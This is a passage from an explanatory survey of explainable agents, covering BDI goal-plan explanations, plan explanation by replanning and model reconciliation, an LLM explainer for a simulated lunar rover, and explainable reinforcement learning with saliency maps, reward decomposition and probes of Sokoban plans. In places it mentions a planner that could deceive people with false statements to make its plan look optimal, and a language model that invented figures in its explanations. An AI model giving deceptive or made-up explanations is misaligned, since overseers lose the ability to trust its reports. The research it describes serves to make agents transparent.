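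Once the full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same, so the difference in length grew as the full explanations got longer. This is probably because actions with long explanations have many goals and choices above them in the tree, and the foil often shares many of these. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two ready-made trees, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics application.

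The result is useful for anyone building a large agent, whose full explanations could become unreadable. But it only concerns length. The conditions in the random trees were arbitrary symbols, so the test could not show whether the remaining factors were the ones a person would want. Also, although the median is flat, the filter can still remove nothing for some questions, like the one about the shop. Winikoff tested separately whether people benefit from the shorter answers.

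### One refusal at three levels

Shortening an explanation doesn't help someone who can't follow its terms. A developer looking for a bug may need to know which plan the software selected, while the robot's owner only wants to know why there is no beer. Yan and colleagues therefore turn the log into narratives at three levels. Here is how they describe the same refusal at each level:

| Level | Written for | What happened |
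|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developers | A message created the goal "owner has beer". The software selected the refusal plan and created intention 59, the plan put together the text of an apology, and the robot sent it. |
| Design | Designers | The robot adopted the goal from the owner but had no plan that applied. It used the plan "too much beer" to handle the failure, and told the owner. |
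| Domain | Users | The robot received a request for a beer, found that the daily limit ruled it out, and refused. |

Each level has three parts: a set of possible events, a mapping that builds each event from events at the level below, and an explanation function that links an event to the earlier ones that explain it. At the implementation level, the function links an action to the most recent goal that belongs to the same intention. At the design level, it links an action to the intention behind it, and the intention to its goal. A designer can follow these links from the robot handing over a beer to its plan for bringing one, and then to the owner's request.

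This partly answers Johnson's 1994 complaint that explanations made of rules contain too much about the program and too little about the subject. However, users benefit most from the domain level, which Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still list as future work in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*. Their prototype produces the other two levels from the logs, but the domain level also requires knowledge about what the system is for, which someone has to collect from its users.

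The refusal also shows that an accurate log can mislead. The implementation narrative ends with the robot removing the goal "owner has beer" because it "is achieved", although the owner has no beer. Jason counts a goal as achieved when the plan for it finishes successfully, as the refusal plan did. A developer who knows Jason may understand this, but the wording would confuse the owner. The design narrative correctly reports that the robot could not accomplish the goal.

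The apology is less accurate. According to the apology, the robot may not give out more than ten beers a day. But the published code defines "too much" as a count greater than ten, so after ten beers the robot will still serve an eleventh. The programmer wrote the apology and the rule separately. A developer can find the discrepancy by following the log to the condition that the software tested, but not from the apology alone.

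### How faithful are the reasons?

An explanation from a goal-plan tree is likely to be faithful, because the conditions it cites are the ones that determined which plans the agent could use. An engineer can also check it. If the rescue robot explains its detour by the belief that a person was at square 14, the engineer can delete the belief, rerun the decision and see whether the robot stays on its route. Langley had this kind of agent in mind when he required explanations to give genuine insight into an agent's reasons.

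The claim depends on the tree matching the program. The tree is a simplified description that can apply to many BDI languages, and the valuings are its weakest part. In the 2026 version, the algorithm reports a preference whenever the agent took one available option over another. But the agent might have used the first suitable plan in its program or picked one at random. If the tree describes that as a free choice, the explanation will include a preference the agent never had. Labelling it as an ordered choice avoids this when the agent follows the order of its plans, but somebody has to know that it does and choose the right label. The 2021 version is safer in this respect if the agent chooses by the programmer's rankings of quality, cost and distance.

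The names in the tree matter too. In another of Winikoff's examples, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but its full explanation includes "I have a task to guide the first responder". Software generated the factors from a tree and a person put them into English, so either step could have introduced the apparent mistake. The drone behaved correctly, but a responder who read the explanation might have expected the drone to guide them.

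People therefore have to write the plans, conditions and names, and update them as the program changes. For a coffee agent, this takes an afternoon. A robot that responds to a landslide needs far more plans, and its explanations can only use the distinctions its programmers thought of. The plan that would send the rescue robot to a resting rescuer has no condition that separates injured people from others, so the explanation can't include that distinction.

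### Where the explanation stops

A faithful explanation can still rest on a false belief, as did the rescue robot's explanation for driving to the heap of clothes. The algorithm looks up whether the robot held the belief at the time, but does not check whether the belief was correct or how the robot came to hold it.

Yan and colleagues take the explanation slightly further, because their log records the source of each new belief, such as the agent's own sensors or a message from another agent. But their explanation function returns nothing further about a new belief, so the chain of reasons ends there. It also ends at a failed action, because the cause may be something in the surroundings that the agent cannot detect. For example, a robot can report that its wheels did not move it forward, but it may not know that they were stuck in mud.

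The rescuer can still use the recorded source of a belief to decide where to look for further explanation. If the belief came from the camera, the rescuer needs a perceptual explanation of the label. If it came from another robot's message, the rescuer has to ask that robot why it believed someone was there.

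## How is a plan explained to someone who expected a different one?

Unlike a BDI agent, an automated planner builds a new plan for every problem, so it has no goal-plan tree to read its reasons from. People tend to question such a plan when they expected a different one.

### How a planner finds a plan

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory. Its planner works from a model of the task, which contains:

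- the initial state, a list of facts that are true at the start, such as "the robot is at the ward";
- the actions, each with its conditions, its effects (the facts it makes true or false) and its cost;
- the goal, which is that the sample is at the laboratory.

A plan works if each action's conditions hold when the robot reaches that action and the goal is true at the end. Its cost is the total cost of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan that works costs less.

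Two corridors lead to the laboratory. The short one takes 5 minutes and the long one takes 8, but this morning builders are blocking the short one. The robot can only drive through a clear corridor, so the fastest plan that works takes 8 minutes. A nurse who doesn't know about the builders asks why the robot went the long way. "It was the fastest plan" is true, but it won't satisfy her, because she can think of a faster one.

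### Trying the person's own suggestion

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, answer such questions by contrastive replanning. Their system, XAI-Plan, makes a new plan that includes the action the person expected and compares it with the original. If the new plan is no better, the comparison justifies the planner's choice by the standard Fox and colleagues proposed. If it is better, the person has improved the plan, which can happen because planners that deal with times and quantities often can't guarantee an optimal plan.

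In the XAI-Plan example, two trucks must deliver two packages to different places. The planner sends one truck to each place, and the plan takes 62 units of time. A user who wants to keep a truck in reserve clicks on the action that loads a package into the second truck and chooses the first truck instead. XAI-Plan can then replan in four ways.

| How it replans | What happens to the trucks |
|---|---|
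| From the start, with the person's action required at some point | The planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks |
| From the start, with the action required within a time window | The same |
| From the moment after the action | One truck delivers both packages, but the earlier steps stay as they were |
| Separately before and after the action | One truck delivers both packages, and the planner also reconsiders the earlier steps |

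Both of the last two methods produce a plan that takes 104 units, so the person learns that keeping a truck in reserve adds 42 units. But the methods give different results when one driver starts far from the trucks. Replanning from the moment after the action keeps that driver's long walk, although the other driver could make both deliveries, and the resulting plan takes 186 units. Replanning both parts produces a plan that takes 104. By the same timings, the original plan with two trucks would take about 124, so the person's idea would be an improvement, but someone who saw only the 186-unit plan would conclude that it was worse.

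Even replanning both parts can fail to address the reason for a suggestion, because the planner may change the earlier steps that prompted it. Borgo and colleagues left it to later work to determine which parts of the situation matter to the person.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues extended the approach in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), after collecting 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three videos. Only 35 of the questions were about why the plan used one action rather than another at a particular moment, which is the type XAI-Plan handles. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why the plan contained an action at all. Krarup and colleagues therefore turn each question into a constraint, such as leaving an action out or doing it before another one, and rerun the planner. People can add further constraints until they are satisfied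 with the explanation or the new plan.

Krarup and colleagues class about 90% of the questions as contrastive. That figure includes the 75 questions about why an action was in the plan, because they take the foil to be a plan without that action. Almost any question about an action would count as contrastive on this reading.

### Describing the difference in words

If people see two long plans side by side, they have to find the differences themselves. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, ACXON, that describes only the differences. It stores facts about both plans in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. It then removes the facts that the plans share and joins the rest into sentences.

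In the paper's example, someone asks a robot for a drink, and the robot has a plan for bringing tea, which takes 6 steps and 27 seconds, and another for bringing cola, which takes 8 steps and 59 seconds. ACXON's description begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'". Under the paper's rules, a plan is better only if it has a lower cost, takes less time and has fewer steps. If one plan has a lower cost but takes longer, the robot doesn't say which is better. None of these measures shows which drink the person would prefer, so the robot may still have to ask.

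Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared ACXON with an earlier algorithm that describes each plan separately, using 30 pairs of plans. At the highest of three levels of detail, ACXON reduced the average number of facts from 306 to 91 and the estimated listening time from 13 minutes to just over 4, which is still far too long for a conversation. At the lowest level, ACXON's descriptions took 9 seconds, compared with 5 for the earlier algorithm's, but the earlier algorithm's contained only the fact that both were plans.

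The researchers estimated these times from word counts, without testing any listeners. The two plans in each pair also solved different problems, while someone who asks "why this plan?" usually has in mind another plan for the same problem. Two plans for the same problem would probably have more in common, so the descriptions might be shorter in practice.

A language model can describe plans more naturally, but it can also invent details. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for a simulated rover based on NASA's VIPER mission. The rover must drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach its exit point within 24 hours. The planner chooses the route by simulating many ways the mission could continue after each choice. The language model interprets a scientist's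 question, reruns the planner with any change the scientist suggests, and describes the result.

Contrastive replanning explains a plan by comparing it with the one the person expected. For example, a scientist might ask why a rover doesn't visit the sites in a different order. When researchers made the planner use one such order, the journey exceeded the time limit, taking 24.45 hours instead of 20.15.

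Ho and colleagues tested the assistant on 115 questions and measured faithfulness as the share of its factual claims supported by the simulation data and the results of its tools. With GPT-5.4 as its language model, the assistant scored 90.9%, against 26.7% for GPT-5.4 without the tools, documents or instructions. However, it used all the expected tools with the right settings for only 46.8% of the questions. It may have answered some of the others correctly in another way, but it could also have accurately described the wrong plan.

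Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers and agreed with human labels 87.8% of the time on a sample. When the two models swapped roles, Opus scored 65.3% as the assistant, but that score is poor evidence about Opus because GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only half the time as a grader. Ho and colleagues did find that Opus invented details. When asked how much time the rover had to spare, it attributed 1.4 hours to one part of the route, a figure no tool had produced.

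The assistant answered consistently when it looked up a number or reran the planner, but inconsistently when asked how the planner worked or why the route took a certain shape, the questions that most needed an explanation. When the researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice at a site against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty only broke ties.

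### Correcting the person's model

Replanning wouldn't help the nurse much. XAI-Plan offers only actions whose conditions hold at that moment, so the short corridor wouldn't appear on its list. She would learn that the robot couldn't go that way, but not that builders were blocking it. Krarup and colleagues point out that people may question a plan because their model of the task differs from the planner's, or because they can't work out everything that follows from the model. Replanning helps with the second problem, but the nurse can already compare 5 with 8 and only needs to know about the builders.

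Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, supply such facts by correcting the differences between the person's model and the robot's. Let R be the robot's model, H the person's model and π the robot's plan, which is optimal in R. C(π, H) is what the plan costs according to H, or infinity if it wouldn't work, and C*(H) is the cost of the best plan in H. An explanation is a set E of corrections, each of which changes one statement in H to agree with R. It is complete if

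C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

which means that the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. A minimal explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

In the nurse's model, the robot's plan costs 8 and the best plan costs 5. The correction "the short corridor is blocked" rules out the plan that costs 5, so the lowest possible cost becomes 8 and the explanation is complete. The nurse may also be unaware that a lift is out of order or that someone has moved the robot's charger. A minimal explanation omits these facts because they don't affect the comparison.

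Model reconciliation should also help with Winikoff's drone, whose contrastive explanation for flying to a charging station left out its low battery. The explanation would mention the low battery if the waiting responder didn't know about it, because guiding the responder would otherwise look like the better plan.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the body. To a person who knows none of this, the tucking looks like a wasted step. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if they later learn that driving also requires a lowered body, they will expect a separate step for that, because they still don't know that tucking lowers the body, and the plan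 will look wrong again.

A monotonic explanation avoids this problem because the plan stays optimal no matter which other corrections from the robot's model the person learns later. For Fetch, the smallest such explanation is that driving requires a lowered body and that tucking in the arm lowers it. It omits the need for a tucked arm, which was the entire minimal explanation. So an explanation that justifies the plan can still leave out what someone needs to know to operate the robot. The person could believe that lowering the body without tucking in the arm would work just as well, and could tip the robot over by trying it.

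Finding a minimal explanation can also take a long time. The search tries single corrections, then pairs and so on, and for each combination a planner must check whether the robot's plan has become optimal. If the models differ in n ways, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for 10 differences. In one test with toy blocks, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds for 3 differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours for 10.

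A faster version replaces the full check with simpler ones, such as whether the robot's plan works in the corrected model. In two of four delivery problems, it returned 3 corrections when a complete explanation needed 5.

The explanations were sometimes much shorter than a full list of differences. In the planetary rover problems, 1 or 2 corrections out of 10 were enough, but the delivery problems needed 4 or 5 out of 5. Chakraborti and colleagues created the "human" models for these tests by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model. Real misunderstandings are unlikely to be random, so explanations for real people could be longer or shorter.

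*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. It notes that optimal planning is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, for systems that mix continuous changes, such as a draining battery, with sudden ones, such as a flipped switch. The nurse would probably accept a plan that works and isn't much slower than the alternatives.

### When nobody knows what the person believes

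Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's model, in the same format as its own. But a nurse doesn't tell the robot what she believes about the corridors. If it wrongly assumed that she knew about the builders, its explanation would leave out the only fact she needed.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes one solution, an explanation that works for several models the person might have. If the robot isn't sure whether the nurse knows about the builders, it mentions them anyway. But the less sure the robot is of what she knows, the longer the explanation gets.

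Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, consider it unrealistic to expect a robot that helps disabled people to know the user's whole model. Their robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair, works out the difference from the user's question. If the user asks why it can't grasp the purple mug, a language model picks out the action and the object, then checks the robot's records in this order:

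1. If the robot doesn't know that kind of object, it says so.
2. If it can already perform the action, it says that the action is possible.
3. If it hasn't located such an object nearby, it gives that as the reason.
4. If a condition for the action is missing, it names the condition. Otherwise, it says that it hasn't been trained to do this.

The robot knows what mugs are but hasn't found a purple one, so it gives the third answer. The procedure needs much less information about the user than Chakraborti and colleagues' method does, but it explains only why an action is unavailable. With it, the robot could tell the nurse why it can't use the short corridor, but not why one of two open corridors is better.

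Besch and colleagues also consider that the robot may be wrong. The original method only moves the person's model towards the robot's, so if the robot mistook a shadow for a barrier, a complete explanation would pass that mistake on to the nurse. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's model, because a planner could otherwise deceive people with false statements that made its plan look optimal. This rule doesn't prevent explanations from repeating errors already in the robot's model.

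The user of the wheelchair robot can object to its explanations. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its record. Users make mistakes too, so it would be safer for the robot to look again before acting on the correction.

### When the agent's own prediction fails

An agent may also need an explanation for itself when events don't go as it predicted. Goal-driven autonomy is a design for agents that can produce such explanations and change their goals in response. Sado and colleagues describe one of these agents, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which works in a simulated world as follows:

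1. A planner produces a series of actions and predicts the state that should follow each one.
2. A controller sends out the actions and compares the results with the predictions.
3. If they differ, the controller looks for a hidden cause that would account for what it observed. This is called abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a possible cause.
4. The controller sets a new goal if the cause calls for one, and the planner makes a new plan.

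Suppose the rescue robot worked this way and reached square 14, where it had predicted that it would find a person, but saw only clothes. Someone may have left the clothes there and walked away, a hidden cause that would justify a new goal of searching nearby. A simpler possible cause is that the image software was wrong. Sado and colleagues list faulty perception and faulty knowledge of the world among the possible causes of a mismatch. An agent that considered only hidden events could send a rescue team to search for someone who was never there.

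ARTUE's explanation is for the agent itself, because the planner needs it to make a better plan. It doesn't have to be in words or account for what any person expected.

### Behaviour that needs no explanation

Instead of explaining a surprising plan, an agent can choose one that the person expects. Explicable planning looks for a plan that reaches the goal in the robot's model and has close to the lowest cost in the person's model, so C(π, H) ≈ C*(H). Suppose the short corridor is open but has a wet floor, so the robot would take 9 minutes to get through it, one minute longer than the long corridor. The robot might still go that way to avoid puzzling the nurse. If builders block the short corridor, the robot has to take the long one and explain why.

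Legible behaviour makes the agent's goal clear early. If two people are waiting at the far end of a hall, a robot can turn towards one of them from the start to show whom it is approaching. This may take it off the shortest path, so people could find its route odd even though its goal is clear.

Both approaches depend on knowing what people expect, which is as hard to find out here as in model reconciliation. One method in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses plans that people have annotated to train a model that estimates how far a new plan departs from their expectations. The planner uses these estimates to guide its search.

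Choosing the plan a person expects works badly when their expectations are wrong. A rescuer who hasn't seen the heat readings expects the robot to stay on its route, so the most explicable plan would be to drive past the warm shape. If the shape were an injured person, the rescuer would much rather the robot took the detour and explained why.

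## How can a learned agent be explained when nobody wrote down its goals?

BDI agents and planners can explain their actions by citing goals that someone wrote down. When an agent learns by trial and error, the programmers only decide what earns or loses points, and training produces a network that picks actions.

### The value of an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward. Many agents learn an action value, Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards count for slightly less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a treasure worth 15 points that the agent reaches on its third move adds 0.99² × 15, or about 14.7, to the value of the first move.

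The agent starts with poor estimates and corrects them as it goes. Each time it takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it shifts Q(s, a) a little way towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount, here 0.99, and the last term is the value of the best action in the new state. Once the estimates are accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest value.

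Suppose the rescue robot had learned to search in this way, and gave a value of 7 to leaving its route and 5 to finishing it. The explanation "It left because 7 is more than 5" would be faithful, but it wouldn't help the rescuer. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing car that swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash, and a single number that combines both reasons doesn't show which one applied.

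A learned agent falls between the data-driven and goal-driven branches of explainable AI. It acts to gain future reward, which looks like pursuing a goal, so tracing its output to input pixels leaves out what the action is for. But methods for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents rely on stored goals and beliefs, which a learned agent doesn't have.

Researchers can try to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning, but several goals usually fit. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that behaviour fully determines the reward only if researchers know the best policy in more than one environment. If people were the only warm things in the robot's training searches, its behaviour there would fit "reach people" and "reach warm things" equally well.

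### Saliency maps for game players

Perceptual methods need no stored goals, and researchers have applied them to agents that play Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents whose network has two outputs: a score for each action, and an estimate of future reward. To find out how much one spot on the screen matters, their program blurs it and runs the network again. They chose blurring because a grey patch, the usual way to hide part of a picture, adds edges and colours that the network might react to. The importance of a spot for the choice of action is

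S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the score for action a on the original frame, u′ₐ is the score on the blurred one, and the sum runs over all the actions. A similar formula gives the spot's importance for the reward estimate.

The researchers' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From the maps, they concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent always behaved the same way. While the agent was lining up the shot, its own paddle was salient but little else was, not even the ball. Before seeing the maps, they had watched it play and thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

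That may be right, but the program blurs only the current frame, and these agents also remember earlier frames. An agent tracking the ball from memory could produce a similar map.

Another weakness of the formula is that it can highlight a spot that didn't influence the agent's choice. Suppose there are three actions, and blurring a spot lowers all their scores by 2. Then S is ½ × (4 + 4 + 4), or 6, but the probability of each action stays the same because it depends only on the differences between the scores. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out a related ambiguity in agents that learn Q. These agents' outputs reflect both how good the situation is and how good each action is, so a salient spot may matter only for judging the situation.

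### Testing what people read into the maps

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. In saliency maps of an agent playing the game, Greydanus and colleagues saw that one end of the wall became salient for the reward estimate and stayed salient for about 70 frames, until the tunnel was finished. One might naturally infer from such a map that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

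Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test inferences like this one. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, and only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as one paper's claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

They then tested three claims on their own agents by changing the game itself instead of blurring the picture:

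- **Tunnels in Breakout.** They moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the tunnel should have stayed salient wherever it was. Its saliency rose when the bricks moved right and fell when they moved left.
- **The score in Amidar,** a game like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. They froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how well the agent did, yet the saliency of the score stayed much the same.
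- **Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, distance had little or no relation to saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring rather than explaining. The result for the score supports the maps more than that conclusion suggests, because the map picked out something odd that did affect the agent, although it could not show how the agent used it. The Breakout result is also consistent with a narrower claim, that the agent had learned about tunnels in one particular place. A map can therefore suggest where to look, but someone then has to change the game to test the guess.

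### Splitting the reward into named parts

Reward decomposition works on the agent's values instead of its input. In most games the points come from several sources, which the program adds up before the agent sees them. Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the sources apart, so the agent learns a separate value for each and acts on their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for a type of reward. In their test game, Cliffworld, the types are cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, the program subtracts the values type by type. Suppose the differences are these:

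| Reward type | Advantage of the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Cliffs | +6 |
| Monsters | +2 |
| Gold | −3 |
| Treasure | −1 |
| Total | +4 |

The agent expects to lose less to cliffs and monsters but also to collect less gold and treasure. With four types of reward, a person can take in the whole list. The video game Dota 2 has more than ten, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the drawbacks combined. For this agent, the drawbacks total 4 and the advantage from cliffs alone is 6, so "cliffs" is a sufficient explanation.

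The explanation also includes the drawbacks that make every listed advantage necessary. To find them, the program adds up all the listed advantages except the smallest, then looks for the smallest set of drawbacks whose total exceeds that sum. Here cliffs are the only listed advantage, so the sum is zero and any drawback exceeds it. The program picks the largest, which is gold. The full explanation is that the agent chose this action because of the cliffs, despite the gold.

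If the advantage on cliffs had been 3.5, it would no longer have outweighed the drawbacks, which total 4. The explanation would also have to include the advantage on monsters, which brings the total to 5.5. The drawback on gold alone does not exceed the 3.5 that remains without monsters, so the minimal explanation would include both drawbacks as well, and therefore every item on the list.

These explanations are accurate only if the separate values are, and an earlier training method got those values wrong. It updated each value as though the agent would choose all its later actions to maximize that value alone. In Cliffworld, an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Its value for gold was calculated as though it would collect the gold afterwards, whereas stepping up to the treasure would have ended the game at once. Juozapaitis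 and colleagues instead update every value on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that the values then converge to the correct ones if the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though in Cliffworld their network's values came very close to the true ones.

The method can correct wrong guesses about an agent's reasons. In another test, an agent had to land a spacecraft, with a large penalty for crashing and a bonus for a safe landing. It also received shaping rewards, small extra rewards that programmers add to guide learning, such as one for staying close to the landing pad. When the agent fired its main engine near the ground, the explanation listed its speed and its distance from the pad as the reasons, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. Most people would assume that the agent fired the engine to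 avoid a crash.

The agent acts on the sum of these values, so the explanation reports quantities that decided the action. This makes it more faithful than most accounts of a learned agent. But people still have to divide the reward into meaningful parts and name them. If a chess program earns one point for winning and nothing otherwise, its reward can't be divided this way. And "cliffs: +6" is a prediction about future losses. It doesn't show which squares the agent expects to cross or whether it has recognised the cliff correctly.

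### A chain of effects

Prashan Madumal and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), supply the missing steps between an action and its reward. Their main example is the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a player builds an army and destroys the enemy's. A person first draws a graph, called an action-influence model, with arrows showing how the quantities that matter in the game affect each other and an action attached to each arrow. For example, building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which allows more soldiers, who can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

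While the agent trains, the program uses the agent's experience to fit an equation to each part of the graph. When someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the chain of arrows from that action to the quantities that earn reward. To keep the answer short, it reports the start and end of the chain and leaves out most of the middle. If someone asks why the agent didn't build a barracks, the program compares the chains for the two actions and reports where they differ.

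The answers resemble the ones Fox and colleagues wanted from planners, since they name what an action makes possible later. But a planner uses its model to choose the action, while the learned agent does not use the StarCraft graph, which describes how the game works rather than how the agent decides. An agent that builds depots only because it built them in this situation during training will get the same explanation as one that anticipates the soldiers.

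### Choosing moments to watch

Explaining one action at a time can take forever, and a person who is deciding whether to rely on an agent may care more about its general habits. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir (2018) designed a program, HIGHLIGHTS, that makes a short video of an agent's most important moments. It scores each state by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the best and worst actions available. If a Pac-Man agent values its moves at 9, 8 and −10, perhaps because a ghost is waiting round one corner, the importance is 19. In an empty corridor where the moves are worth 5, 4.9 and 4.8, it is 0.2. The program keeps the highest-scoring states, with a few frames before and after each. A second version also avoids showing several scenes that look alike.

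The score depends on the agent's own estimates, so the video leaves out moments of danger that the agent hasn't learned to recognise, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to see. The score also counts a terrible option even if no sensible player would consider it.

A video shows what the agent did but not why. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Amir and two co-authors laid saliency maps over HIGHLIGHTS videos of Pac-Man agents so that viewers could also see which parts of the screen affected each choice. This addresses one problem with saliency maps, that someone has to decide which of thousands of frames to look at. It doesn't fix the problem that Atrey and colleagues found, and may make it worse, because a viewer who sees the same pattern in several dramatic scenes will be more likely to believe in it.

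### Borrowing the players' reasons

Upol Ehsan and colleagues took a very different approach in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). They asked people to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river, and to say aloud why they made each move. They then trained a neural network on the transcripts. Given the game board and a move, the network produces a sentence like one a player might say. When a learned agent plays, the network supplies a reason in plain English for each of the agent's moves.

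The network's sentences can be plausible without being faithful, because they come from what people said about their own play. The network gets the board and the move, but not the values that led the agent to choose it, so two agents that make the same move on the same board for different reasons will get the same rationale. For example, a person would explain the Pong agent's paddle movements by the ball, and a network trained on people's explanations would do the same, even if the agent was repeating a memorised series of moves.

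The researchers could also change how the reasons sounded without changing the agent. One version of the network received only the part of the board around the frog and produced short reasons about nearby obstacles. Another received the whole board and produced longer reasons that sounded more strategic.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale need not reveal how the agent decided, but they argue that people's explanations don't either. Someone who explains why they braked isn't reporting the activity of their neurons, and we still find the explanation useful. Rationales are also quick to produce and take no technical knowledge to understand, which matters to someone who works beside a robot and has seconds to react.

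The comparison with people only partly holds. We understand a driver's reasons partly because we would have similar ones ourselves, and we expect the driver to act on them again. A learned agent may have nothing like the reason given in its rationale, so its next action may not fit that reason. Langley would not count such a rationale as an explanation. It might still serve as a running commentary, provided nobody uses it to predict what the agent will do or to find out what went wrong.

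### Plans inside the network

These methods leave open whether a learned agent has anything like a plan of its own. Since 2024, researchers have looked for plans inside trained networks, often using Sokoban as a test case, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with no built-in planner or model of the game. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these directions from the activations.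 The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan became more accurate.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also tested whether changing the plan changed the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for every answer it can give, and adding an answer's weights to a square's activations should make the network represent that answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the correct direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. In the last layer, the change worked in 98.8% of cases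 for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path. Changes of the same size from untrained probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. The evidence from the first layer is weaker for boxes, where the change worked in 56.2% of cases with trained probes and 31.5% with untrained ones.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar Sokoban network's plan can be read without a probe. Its hidden layers have 96 channels, each a grid of activations the size of the board, and many of them mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in one direction. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent's own movements better than probes did (53.2% against 20.7%). The researchers attribute this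 difference to the probes' reliance on channels that are only correlated with the plan.

They could also follow how the plan forms. Activation spreads a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activation, which travels back along a dead-end path and erases it. When there are two possible paths for a box, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other.

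A learned network can also contain a counterpart to beliefs. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the network's activations, and that when the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the network uses an internal stand-in for the board, but adds that people can't read this stand-in without tools such as probes.

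### Would a cognitive explanation be literally true?

Suppose someone says that a Sokoban agent pushed a box down because it planned to take the box round a wall. If the channels contain that path, and editing the path makes the agent push the box elsewhere, the explanation is about as literally true as one from a BDI agent. A stored plan caused the push, although no programmer wrote the plan.

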